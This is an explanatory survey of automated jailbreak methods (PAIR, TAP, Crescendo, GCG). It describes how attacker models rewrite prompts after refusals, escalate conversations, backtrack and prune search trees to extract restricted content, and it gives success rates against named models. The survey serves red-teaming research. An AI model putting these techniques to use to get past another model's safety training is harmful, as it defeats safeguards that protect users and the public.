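# Multi-turn jailbreak attacks on language models: how PAIR, TAP and Crescendo adapt to the target's replies

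## Jailbreaks and attacks that depend on the target's replies

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. In 2023 researchers began to automate the search, in some cases by using a second language model that reads each reply from the model under attack and uses it to write the next prompt. The three methods that define this approach are PAIR (October 2023), TAP (December 2023) and Crescendo (April 2024). All three are old for this field, and newer attacks outperform them, but in papers from the autumn of 2026 researchers still run or cite them and still disagree about what kind of attack they are.

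### Safety training and refusal

Language models learn from text scraped from the internet, some of which is toxic or dangerous. Developers therefore add safety training, a later stage that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced TAP, describes this training for early versions of GPT-4. Experts from many fields wrote prompts that exposed the model's failures, and the developers then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of replies steer further training. Developers often also add a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and sometimes guardrails, which are separate filters that block undesired outputs.

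Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that public chatbots refuse direct, plainly inappropriate requests, "at least on the surface". Safety training changes what a model tends to answer, but the model may still be able to answer requests it usually refuses. In the Crescendo paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe jailbreaks as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

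A jailbreak succeeds only if the target's reply gives the attacker what they asked for. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a request for instructions on cutting down a stop sign. The attack fails if the model refuses or if it explains how to make a stop sign instead. A person or a program therefore has to compare the reply with what the attacker wanted.

### What the attacker can see

The model under attack is the target. Attackers differ in how much of it they can inspect, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

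- White-box: the attacker has the model's parameters (its weights), can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output.
- Black-box with logits: the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the scores the model assigns to each possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one.
- Black-box, generation only: the attacker sends text and reads text.

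PAIR, TAP and Crescendo all work at the generation-only level. According to *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, an attacker at this level cannot see the target's parameters, logits, hidden states, safety classifiers or system prompt. An ordinary customer of a commercial model has roughly the same access. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that a company cannot prevent such attacks by keeping the details of its model secret. Each prompt sent to the target is one query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it uses.

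GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) shows how differently an attack can work when the weights are open. Zou and colleagues published it in July 2023, three months before PAIR. GCG leaves the user's request as it stands and appends a suffix, a string of tokens that the algorithm optimises. It aims to make the model open its reply with an agreeing phrase. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y^*$ the agreeing phrase, the algorithm searches for the suffix that minimises

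$$L(s) = -\log p(y^* \mid x, s).$$

The algorithm uses gradients of this loss to find promising replacements for each token in the suffix. It tries a batch of single-token swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The assumption is that a model whose reply starts with agreement will continue to comply.

GCG's feedback is the probability that the target assigns to a phrase the attacker chose beforehand, not the reply the target would actually write. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced PAIR, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 queries per goal, whereas PAIR often needs fewer than twenty. GCG's suffixes usually read as gibberish, which makes them easy for a filter to catch, while PAIR and TAP produce prompts in ordinary language.

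An attacker without access to a model's weights can still use GCG by optimising the suffix on another model. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on small open models and then sent them to commercial ones. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and on 2.1% of requests to Claude. A prompt or conversation found on one model is said to transfer when it also works on another. The attacker does not change the suffix in response to the commercial model's replies.

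### Attacker model, target and judge

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of the literature on multi-turn jailbreaks, describes three roles: an attacker, a victim (the target) and a judge. The attacker can be a human operator, a fixed template, an optimiser or a team of software agents. Russinovich and colleagues carried out Crescendo by hand before they built a tool to automate it. In the automated versions of PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, the attacker is a language model, called the attacker model. It is given a goal, which is the restricted content the attack tries to obtain, and instructions for pursuing it.

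The judge is the model or rule that decides whether a reply fulfils the goal, often with a score. PAIR's judge returns yes or no. TAP's returns a number from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as success. Crescendo's returns a yes-or-no flag, a percentage and a written explanation, while a separate judge checks for refusals. Researchers use these judgments to measure afterwards how many attacks worked, and also to steer an attack in progress by sending the verdict on the last reply back to the attacker model. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the two uses separate symbols and call the steering version an in-loop evaluator. They warn that using the same model for both can inflate the results.

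Papers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of either goals or attempts that the judge classifies as successful. The two rates can differ widely. Russinovich and colleagues ran automated Crescendo ten times on each of 50 goals against GPT-4. On average, 56.2% of the attempts succeeded, but the attack succeeded at least once on 98% of the goals. Both rates also depend on the search budget, which is the number of queries, turns, retries and restarts that the attack may use.

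### What it means to depend on replies

Feng and colleagues state the distinction formally. Write $g$ for the goal, $q_t$ for the prompt at step $t$, $r_t$ for the target's reply and $s_t$ for the judge's signal about that reply. Let $A$ stand for the attacker, which draws prompts from a probability distribution because language models generate text by sampling. A static attack draws the whole list of prompts at once, from the goal alone:

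$$(q_1, \dots, q_T) \sim A(\,\cdot \mid g).$$

A response-dependent attack (Feng and colleagues say "interactive") draws the prompts one at a time, each from the goal, everything that has happened so far and, where the method uses them, the judge's signals:

$$q_t \sim A(\,\cdot \mid g,\; q_{<t},\; r_{<t},\; s_{<t}).$$

The subscript $<t$ means "all the earlier ones". An attack depends on the target's replies if changing one earlier reply, with the goal and earlier prompts held fixed, could change the next prompt. Otherwise the attack is static, however many messages it contains.

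Even an attack that adapts to the target's replies must base its first prompt on the goal alone, because there are no replies yet. In their main experiments, Chao and colleagues ran PAIR as 30 separate streams of at most three prompts each, so up to 30 of the 90 possible queries were sent before their stream had received any reply.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between offline and online prompt generation. In offline generation, the attacker writes the sequence of prompts before the interaction begins and then follows it. The attack is static if the prompts are not changed later. In online generation, the attacker writes each prompt during the interaction, using the current history and feedback, which makes the attack response-dependent. Neither term specifies the attacker's strategy, so an attack can follow a plan made in advance without being static. For example, Zhang and colleagues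 code Crescendo as combining a fixed strategy (always start harmless, always escalate) with online generation.

Many papers would call response-dependent attacks "adaptive", but Nasr and colleagues use that word for an attacker who studies a particular defence and changes the attack to counter its design, with a large computing budget. TAP rewrites its prompts after every round of replies, so it is response-dependent, but they count it, when run off the shelf with a modest budget, among the generic attacks that fail their standard. A defence that survives TAP has shown that it can withstand an attacker who reads replies, but not necessarily one who has read the paper describing the defence.

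Defenders can also exploit an attack's reliance on replies. *D-Judge* (2026) proposes a defence that rewrites the target's outputs without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's in-loop judge wrongly assesses the attack's progress. Misleading the judge would not help against a static script that doesn't use one.

### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

A turn is one user message and the target's reply to it within a conversation. An attack that uses the target's replies to write later prompts is multi-turn for the attacker, but it may not be for the target, because each prompt can be sent in a new conversation.

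A language model called through a programming interface works from the text it receives in that call. To continue a conversation, the calling program sends the earlier messages along with the new one. An attack program can therefore keep separate histories for the attacker model and the target, and the two don't have to match.

In PAIR, the attacker model's input includes the earlier attempts, but the target's does not. When the attacker writes its third prompt, its input contains the goal, the first two prompts, the target's two replies and the judge's two verdicts. The target's input contains the third prompt and nothing from the earlier attempts. Chao and colleagues state that the target answers "without context or history". TAP works the same way along each branch of its search tree. Both methods use refinement, which means rewriting a failed prompt and sending it in a new conversation.

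Crescendo also keeps a conversation history for the target. By the third turn, the target's input contains the first two questions, its answers to them and a new question, which typically refers to its latest answer. Moving towards the goal in small steps within one conversation like this is called escalation. The attacker model's history and the target's differ only in how they handle refusals. When the target refuses, the program deletes that exchange from the target's history and tries another question from the same point, which is called backtracking. The attacker model keeps a record of the refused question, but the target's input shows no refusals.

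| Method | What the attacker model has when it writes | What the target has when it replies | What the judge has when it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | All earlier prompts, replies and verdicts in its stream | The new prompt alone | The latest prompt and reply |
| TAP | All earlier prompts, replies and scores on its branch | The new prompt alone | The goal and the latest reply |
| Crescendo | All earlier questions, refused ones included, with summaries of replies, scores and the latest reply | The conversation so far, without refused exchanges | The goal and the latest reply |

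Papers disagree about which column "multi-turn" refers to. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) classify TAP as single-turn and PAIR as multi-turn, arguing that PAIR treats each refinement as a step in an adversarial conversation. *GRAF* (2025) lists PAIR as single-turn and Crescendo as multi-turn. Giving PAIR and TAP different labels is hard to defend, since Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as a special case of TAP with one branch and no discarding of prompts. *GRAF*'s labels follow the target's column, which seems more useful for describing what the target was exposed to.

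A successful run of PAIR or TAP produces one prompt that works by itself, while a successful run of Crescendo produces a conversation whose last message may mean little without the rest. Before TAP sends candidate prompts to the target, it deletes any that no longer ask for the same information as the goal. Crescendo's opening questions would fail that check because they only touch on the surrounding topic.

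*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting the maximum number of turns for every multi-turn protocol and whether conversation state is reset between trials. Both details help readers compare published results.

### Hard cases

A multi-turn attack is static if changing the target's replies would not change the attacker's next message. For example, an attacker might write five messages in advance and send them in order to a target that sees the whole conversation. The Contextual Interaction Attack comes close to this, because a single call to a language model produces all the turns, as Russinovich and colleagues describe it. The target's replies still matter, because each one becomes part of the context for the next. A scripted message can even refer to them ("expand on your second point"), although the attacker has not read them. PAIR is the reverse, because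 its attacker reads the replies but its target sees each prompt without the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues point out that a script cannot recover when a message fails. It also cannot stop once the target has complied, and the leftover messages may push the target back towards refusal.

Many-shot jailbreaking resembles a conversation but takes place in a single turn. The attacker fills one prompt with a long series of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. The suggested number of examples is 128, which came to about 33,000 tokens when Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt the method for comparison. The target replies only once, so the attack cannot depend on an earlier reply. Li and colleagues exclude single prompts with fabricated dialogues from their corpus of multi-turn attacks, and the formal definition also excludes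 them.

Repeated sampling is harder to classify because a judge does read the replies. An attacker sends the same prompt up to fifty times, relying on the randomness in the target's output, and the judge stops the run at the first success. The replies affect only how many times the prompt is sent, so the attack is static with a stopping rule. Fifty tries at one prompt can succeed where one try fails, so part of any response-dependent attack's success may come from the number of tries rather than from reading the replies.

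A planned script with repairs is hard to classify. The attacker generates the whole sequence of messages offline and follows it until the target refuses, then rewrites the refused message and continues. Zhang and colleagues code two published attacks, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker, as offline generation with "response-driven" refinement. Both are response-dependent by the formal definition, since a refusal changes the wording of what comes next, but the dependence can be slight. An attacker that only rephrases its request after a refusal uses one bit of information from the reply, whereas Crescendo bases its next question on the content of the last answer. If the target never refuses, a script with repairs produces the same transcript as one without. Response dependence is therefore a property of the procedure, and a reader cannot always establish it from the transcript alone.

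Specialists working from the full papers also find this boundary difficult. Two reviewers independently coded the 45 attacks in Li and colleagues' corpus and agreed on 40. They disagreed mostly about whether an attack updated its strategy while running (online) or only in preparation (offline), and whether several branches amounted to a coordinated search.

### How the 2026 systematization sorts multi-turn attacks

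Li and colleagues completed their literature search on August 10, 2026. They count an attack as multi-turn if it involves at least two queries with their replies, or if it coordinates several conversations towards one jailbreak. Their classification asks where in the interaction the attacker organises the harmful intent, and it has four classes:

- Dialogue escalation: the content of the messages gradually shapes the context, so that a later request seems to follow naturally from earlier ones.
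- Strategy refinement: the goal stays fixed while the attacker plans or revises the route towards it.
- Trajectory branching: the attacker explores several related lines of attack and uses what it finds on one to guide the others. Independent candidate prompts, with no such exchange of information, do not qualify.
- Session splitting: the attacker divides the goal into harmless-looking parts, pursues each in a separate session and combines the answers outside.

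The classes overlap by design, so an attack can have several labels. In the paper's full table, 40 of the 45 attacks are labeled as dialogue escalation, 32 as strategy refinement, eight as trajectory branching and three as session splitting. Crescendo has the two most common labels because it escalates a dialogue and revises its approach in response to the target's replies.

PAIR and TAP fit less clearly within the systematization's scope. Li and colleagues call TAP the canonical case of tree search when they discuss branching, but leave it out of the table of 45. PAIR appears only in the introduction, as a reference for automated search. Both methods send many queries and read the replies, so the scope as worded seems to include them. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues mostly consider the exchange from the target's side, where PAIR and TAP present a series of isolated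 prompts.

The classes also don't settle whether an attack depends on replies. "Strategy refinement" includes a subclass of fixed-strategy attacks, whose message sequences the attacker constructs entirely offline and executes as written. These attacks carry the same pair of labels as Crescendo, which adapts to replies. Li and colleagues place SEMA, a trained attacker, among the attacks that optimise their strategy from feedback, while Feng and colleagues, several of whom built it, describe it as writing its whole plan in one shot. Both descriptions make sense, because SEMA was rewarded during training according to targets' replies, but when it attacks, it commits to every message before the target has answered the first, which makes the attack itself static.

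## PAIR: rewriting one prompt after each refusal

PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. Chao and colleagues modelled it on social engineering, the practice of talking people into breaking a rule. They wanted to automate what people were already doing by hand: write a jailbreak in ordinary language, see how it fails, rewrite it. The attack looks for a single prompt. If $P$ is that prompt and $T(P)$ is the target's probability distribution over replies to it, the problem is to

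$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{Judge}(P, R) = 1, \quad R \sim T(P).$$

The wording of that one prompt has to do all the work.

### One run, step by step

Before a run starts, the attacker model receives a long system prompt. It contains the goal, a general kind of framing to use, a required output format, and several examples with explanations of why they might succeed. The attacker's history is empty at this point. Each round then has four steps:

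1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt $P$.
2. The target receives $P$ in a new conversation and writes a reply $R$.
3. The judge reads $P$ and $R$ and returns a score $S$, which is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
4. If $S = 1$, the program returns $P$ and stops. If $S = 0$, it adds $P$, $R$ and $S$ to the attacker's history, and the next round begins.

From the second round on, the attacker also writes a short assessment of why the last prompt failed and what to change. The format puts this assessment before the new prompt. Because language models write from left to right, the attacker bases the new prompt on the assessment it has just written.

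Suppose a run lasts three rounds. In the first, the attacker has nothing to assess, so it writes $P_1$ from its instructions alone. The target refuses outright ($R_1$), and the judge returns $S_1 = 0$. In the second round, the attacker reads $P_1$, $R_1$ and $S_1$, identifies which part of the request led to the refusal, and writes $P_2$. The target answers a harmless related question instead ($R_2$), so $S_2$ is also 0. In the third round, the attacker reads both failed attempts and its own earlier assessment, concludes that $P_2$ strayed from the goal, and writes $P_3$. The reply $R_3$ contains the restricted content, the judge returns $S_3 = 1$, and the program outputs $P_3$.

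With a yes-or-no judge, the attacker in this loop only ever receives a score of 0, because a 1 ends the run. It learns from $S_1$ and $S_2$ only that it has to try again, and everything it learns about the target comes from the text of the replies. Chao and colleagues' instructions to the attacker describe a score from 1 to 10, and a judge that used the whole scale could indicate that $P_2$ came closer than $P_1$.

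The attacker's system prompt comes in three versions, one for each way of framing the request. Role-play places the request inside a fiction, logical appeal gives reasons to comply with it, and authority endorsement cites a source the target might trust. All three come from earlier research on how people persuade one another. PAIR normally runs them in parallel.

### Breadth and depth

One run of this loop is a stream. PAIR runs $N$ streams in parallel, each for at most $K$ rounds, and stops early if it finds a jailbreak. Each round uses one query to the target, so PAIR makes at most $N \times K$ queries per goal. The default is 30 streams of 3 rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries. Each stream keeps its own history, so refusals in one don't affect the prompts in another.

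The same 90 queries could be divided into three streams of depth 30 instead of 30 streams of depth 3. This would reduce the number of opening prompts from 30 to three, and the last prompt in each stream would draw on 29 earlier replies instead of two. Chao and colleagues suggest that depth suits tasks that need a lot of refinement, while breadth suits a shallow search over many starting points. They found that breadth worked well and recommend using many more streams than rounds.

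That recommendation is based partly on a test against Vicuna, an open model with light safety training. Streams could run to depth 12, but success was most likely at the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond about 50 rounds, PAIR did worse because the attacker got stuck in a loop.

The thirty streams supply thirty different prompts, rather than repeated samples of the target's reply to one prompt. Chao and colleagues set the attacker's temperature to 1, which keeps its output varied, and the target's to 0, which makes it pick the most likely next token every time. Sending one prompt to such a target thirty times would produce more or less the same reply each time.

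### Results from 2023 and 2024

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark divided evenly into ten categories. The attacker was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier they chose because it raised few false alarms. The success rates below are the percentages of requests for which PAIR found a jailbreak.

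| Target | Goals jailbroken | Average queries in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude-1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude-2 | 0% | – |

The last column excludes failed runs, which each use all 90 queries. Including them, PAIR used about 121 queries per success on GPT-4 and about 2,200 per success on Llama-2. The 13.7 for Claude-1 is an average over three goals.

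For comparison, Chao and colleagues took ten of the most successful human-written templates from a public website and inserted each goal into each template. The templates' success rates averaged 56% on Vicuna, 17% on Gemini-Pro and 3% on GPT-4. The comparison with PAIR, which shows a large gap on GPT-4, is biased in both directions. The templates had the advantage of being chosen because they were already known to work, but PAIR could try up to 90 prompts per goal, while the 3% is the average for a single template.

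The PAIR paper attributes the attack's failures on Llama-2 and the Claude models to extensive safety training. Even so, PAIR's success rate on Llama-2 varies between experiments. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) also used Mixtral to attack Llama-2-7B with PAIR and reported 34%, compared with 4% in the PAIR paper, though they used 50 goals from another benchmark and a different judge.

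All seven targets are now obsolete, and PAIR succeeds less often on their successors. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested it on three small commercial models with a limit of ten queries per goal. It succeeded on 39% of goals with GPT-4.1-mini, 22% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 2% with Claude Haiku 5.5. These rates are low partly because of the query limit, and perhaps also because the attacker was still Mixtral, a model from 2023.

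Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran PAIR with a newer attacker model and a limit of 96 queries (8 streams of depth 12). The attack succeeded in 7.66% of 4,346 attempts on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and in 4.70% of 3,766 attempts on Fable 5, where a software bug cut the campaign short. Franco counted an attempt as a success only if four of five independent judge models agreed. On Opus 4.8, this rule excluded more than four fifths of the successes that the attack's own scorer had flagged.

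### What happens when parts are changed or removed

The choice of attacker model makes a large difference. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna with three attackers:

| Attacker | Goals jailbroken | Average queries in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three attacker models by the researchers' figures, and they were surprised that it came last. They offer two explanations. One is that GPT-3.5 has safety training of its own, which gets in the way of writing jailbreaks. The other is that they could not start GPT-3.5's output themselves so that it continued in the required format, as they could with an open model. GPT-3.5 tended to invent an assessment in the first round, when there was no earlier prompt to assess.

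Later work fits the first explanation. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their attacker models to remove the safety training, then ran PAIR and three other attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Once the attackers no longer refused, more capable models were better attackers. Average success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, and correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science questions than on the scientific and technical ones. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

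The ten-point gap between Mixtral and Vicuna as attackers probably understates how much the choice of attacker matters, because the target was easy to jailbreak. Against Llama-3-8B, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured a 66% success rate for PAIR with Mixtral and 20% with Vicuna. Tan and colleagues also found a drop on Qwen2.5-7B, from 57% to 37%, with ten queries.

Chao and colleagues also removed parts of the attacker's instructions, again with Mixtral attacking Vicuna. With the full instructions, the attack succeeded on 93% of goals. Removing the examples lowered the rate to 76% and made the prompts more direct and less inventive. Removing the assessment lowered it to 87%. They take the six-point drop as a sign that reasoning about the last failure improves the search, but the evidence is weak. The same attacker and target scored 88% in the main results, so two runs of what looks like the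 same configuration differ by five points, nearly as much as the drop from removing the assessment. The 17-point drop from removing the examples is harder to attribute to chance.

So the examples given to the attacker at the start seem to have mattered more than its written reasoning about the replies. *IterInject* (2026) reports a comparable result for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. On one measure, a well-chosen starting template alone scored 24.2%, repeated refinement of a raw prompt scored 18.3%, and the two together scored 66.7%. If PAIR behaves the same way, its examples and feedback complement each other, and refinement helps most when it starts from a good prompt.

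Which of PAIR's framings works best depends on the models involved. In the original experiments, role-play found 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna, and authority endorsement was typically the least effective. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found the opposite order when they ran PAIR's three published templates with Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker. After three rounds in a single stream, authority endorsement had succeeded on 69% of 100 goals against Mistral-7B and 75% against Qwen3-0.6B. Role-play had succeeded on 53% and 61%, the lowest of the three in both cases. A defence aimed at role-play because of the Vicuna result would therefore have targeted the least effective framing in these later tests.

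The framings also succeeded on different goals. At least one of the three worked on 88% of goals against Mistral-7B and 93% against Qwen3-0.6B, well above the best single framing. On Vicuna, everything other than role-play added only six goals to those role-play had achieved. PAIR spreads its streams over all three framings, which helps a lot when no single framing dominates and loses little when one does.

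### How much do the replies contribute?

PAIR's distinctive feature is its use of the target's replies, but most of its successes on Vicuna came on the first or second query, when the attacker had seen at most one reply. A sceptic could argue that PAIR is mainly a good generator of opening prompts, run thirty times, and that its feedback loop seldom matters.

A fair amount of evidence supports this view. Successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average. If the thirty streams advance together, the first thirty queries are all opening prompts, so a success at the tenth did not depend on feedback. Sabbaghi and colleagues extended PAIR from three rounds to fifteen on Llama-2-7B, a much harder target than Vicuna, and the twelve extra rounds produced two more successes, or 11% of the total. In Franco's campaign against Opus 4.8, the successes were somewhat more spread out but still concentrated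 in the first two rounds. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that most of the existing defences it tested failed within PAIR's first iteration.

Much of PAIR's advantage over fixed disguises may come from rewriting the request in fluent, specific language, which needs no feedback. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play templates, succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8, and Franco therefore concludes that adaptive attacks account for nearly all the remaining risk. But another attack in the same campaign succeeded in 3.00% of attempts by rewriting the request once, using persuasion techniques, without ever reading a reply. PAIR's success rate was higher, at 7.66%, but it had up to 96 queries and covered only part of the same set of requests.

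We would expect successes to fall in later rounds whether or not feedback helps, because a run ends at its first success, so easy goals drop out early and harder ones remain. In an invented example with 100 goals, half are easy, and any prompt has an 80% chance of succeeding on them. The other half are hard, and an opening prompt has a 5% chance, which doubles to 10% once the attacker has read a refusal. The first round yields 42.5 successes on average. The second yields 12.75, with 8 from the remaining easy goals and 4.75 from the hard ones. Successes fall by 70% even though feedback doubles the attacker's chances on every hard goal. The timing of successes therefore cannot settle whether feedback helps.

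A better test asks whether later prompts do better than the same number of fresh starts. Maple and colleagues did not set out to make this comparison, but their figures allow a rough version of it, because they used a single stream. Averaged over the three framings, PAIR succeeded on 20% of goals against Mistral-7B after one round, 40% after two and 59% after three. If the second and third prompts had been fresh attempts with the same 20% chance, the total after three would have been at most

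$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^3 \approx 49\%,$$

and lower than that if some goals are harder than others, since fresh attempts would keep failing on the same ones. PAIR beat this ceiling by ten points. Against Qwen3-0.6B it did not. One round succeeded on 31%, which puts the ceiling at about 68%, and PAIR reached 67% after three rounds.

The same data allow a small comparison of breadth and depth, using three queries either way. On Mistral-7B, trying three framings with one prompt each covered 48% of goals, while running one framing for three rounds covered 59% on average. On Qwen3-0.6B the two were about level, at 66% and 67%. This is consistent with the advice to prefer many streams, since the default streams are themselves three rounds deep. It suggests that the second and third rounds are worth running, at least on some targets, and that the wasted queries in a deep search come after them.

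Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that after a few refusals PAIR's attacker tends to move away from the original goal, because a milder request is the easiest way to stop the target refusing. The yes-or-no verdict also gives the attacker no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. They replaced the verdict with the loss that GCG uses and had a language model use it to compare better and worse prompts. With this method, 37% of the successes on Llama-2-7B came after the third round, compared with 11% for PAIR. On a version of Llama-3-8B with extra protection, the share was 57%. More rounds can therefore help when the feedback is informative enough, but this loss requires token probabilities, which an attacker who can see only the generated text does not have.

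It is less clear whether an attacker can get a comparably useful signal from text alone. Tan and colleagues used a judge that scores each reply for relevance, specificity and completeness, so the attacker can see what was missing. On Qwen2.5-7B, their attack succeeded on 86% of goals in ten queries, against 57% for PAIR. Their attack also switches between strategies and restarts stalled streams from the best result so far, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the judge. Panfilov and colleagues kept PAIR's attacker fixed and swapped in judges of different quality. Better judges picked out the best prompt more reliably, but the share of goals on which at least one of 25 prompts worked barely changed. This means a more accurate overall score did little to help the attacker write better prompts. Separate scores for different faults might help, but Panfilov and colleagues did not test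 them in that experiment.

The replies may still be informative when the scores are not. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) argues that a filter which refuses accurately and early helps PAIR's attacker, because each refusal marks a wording to avoid. As evidence, it plots PAIR's successes against an input filter, and the curve reaches 100% by the fifth step. But the curve appears to include only attacks that eventually succeeded. If so, it would reach 100% however many other attacks failed, and it shows only how many steps the successful ones took.

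PAIR's high success rates probably owe more to a capable, well-instructed attacker and many starting points than to its use of the target's refusals. Feedback adds a real but uneven gain in the second and third rounds. Even the ten-point excess on Mistral-7B may arise because the attacker sees its own failed prompts and avoids repeating them, which it could do without the target's replies. Chao and colleagues removed the examples and the assessment in their ablations but always kept the replies. Separating the two effects would require running PAIR with the same number of streams and rounds, showing the attacker its earlier prompts but withholding the target's replies.

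## TAP: branching into many prompts and discarding the weak ones

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) aims to try a wider range of prompts than PAIR and waste fewer queries on ones that cannot work. Both changes should help if PAIR succeeds mainly because it tries many good prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues kept PAIR's loop but replaced its separate streams with a tree, in which one failed prompt can lead to several new ones and a second model discards weak candidates.

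### One round

Each node of the tree holds one prompt and a history of the prompts, replies and scores that led to it. The root holds only the goal. Three numbers set the shape of the tree:

- The branching factor $b$ is the number of new prompts the attacker model writes from each surviving node.
- The width $w$ is the largest number of nodes that can survive a round.
- The depth $d$ is the largest number of rounds.

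Alongside the attacker and the target, TAP uses an evaluator, which was GPT-4 in the original experiments. It checks whether prompts are on topic and also serves as the judge. A round has four steps:

1. **Branch.** For each surviving node, the attacker reads that node's history and writes $b$ new prompts. As in PAIR, it first writes an assessment of what to change.
2. **Discard off-topic prompts.** The evaluator compares each new prompt with the goal, and the program deletes any that no longer ask for the same information. The target never receives them.
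3. **Query and score.** The program sends each remaining prompt to the target in a new conversation, and the evaluator scores the reply from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the run. Otherwise the program adds the prompt, reply and score to the node's history.
4. **Keep the best $w$.** If more than $w$ nodes remain, the program keeps the $w$ with the highest scores, breaks ties arbitrarily and deletes the rest.

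*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, a general method that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps a fixed number of the best. If $C_t$ is the set of on-topic prompts in round $t$ and $r(p)$ is the score of the reply to prompt $p$, the survivors are

$$S_{t+1} = \mathrm{Top}_w(C_t;\, r).$$

Here is an invented round with $b = 3$ and $w = 2$, which starts from two surviving nodes, A and B:

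| New prompt | Written from | On topic? | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | Yes | 6 | Kept |
| A2 | A | Yes | 5 | Kept |
| A3 | A | No | Never sent | Deleted in step 2 |
| B1 | B | Yes | 3 | Deleted in step 4 |
| B2 | B | No | Never sent | Deleted in step 2 |
| B3 | B | Yes | 1 | Deleted in step 4 |

The attacker wrote six prompts and the target received four. In the next round, the attacker writes three new prompts from A1 and three from A2. When it works from A1, its context contains A and A1 with their replies, but nothing about A2. The line that started with B has ended, although PAIR would have continued both lines and a later rewrite of B1 might have worked.

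With $b = 1$ and both kinds of discarding switched off, the tree becomes a single chain, which is one PAIR stream. PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems by attacking them, implements PAIR as TAP with a width of 1, a branching factor of 1 and no topic check (Microsoft, *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.pair_orchestrator*).

### What TAP was meant to fix

Mehrotra and colleagues found two weaknesses in PAIR. One was that many of its parallel streams opened with prompts that followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every stream starts with the same instructions and an empty history. In TAP, the attacker writes only $b$ prompts from any one history. From the second round on, different nodes have different histories, which should lead to more varied prompts.

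This criticism applies most strongly to the first version of PAIR, which gave all its streams the same system prompt. The later version divides the streams among three framings, so its opening prompts should overlap less.

The other weakness was that most of the prompts the attacker wrote were off topic. One might expect the attacker to learn from such a mistake if it stayed in the history with a low score. Mehrotra and colleagues observed the opposite. If $O_i$ means that the $i$-th prompt is off topic, they found

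$$\Pr(O_i \mid O_{i-1}) > \Pr(O_i \mid \text{not } O_{i-1}).$$

An off-topic prompt therefore wastes a query and makes the next prompt more likely to be off topic too. Deleting it before the attacker builds on it prevents both problems. These observations come from one attacker model, Vicuna-13B, and a more capable attacker might stray less from the goal.

### How many queries a tree needs

In the original experiments, $b = 4$, $w = 10$ and $d = 10$. Suppose the evaluator never finds a prompt off topic and no prompt succeeds. The first round starts from the root and sends 4 prompts. All four survive, so the second round sends 16. Ten of those survive, so the third round sends 40, as does every round after it. In general, the total over $d$ rounds is

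$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} b \cdot \min(b^{\,i-1}, w),$$

which for ten rounds comes to $4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340$. Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser ceiling of $w \times b \times d = 400$, which treats every round as a full one. (Their own sum has one term too many for ten rounds and comes to 380.)

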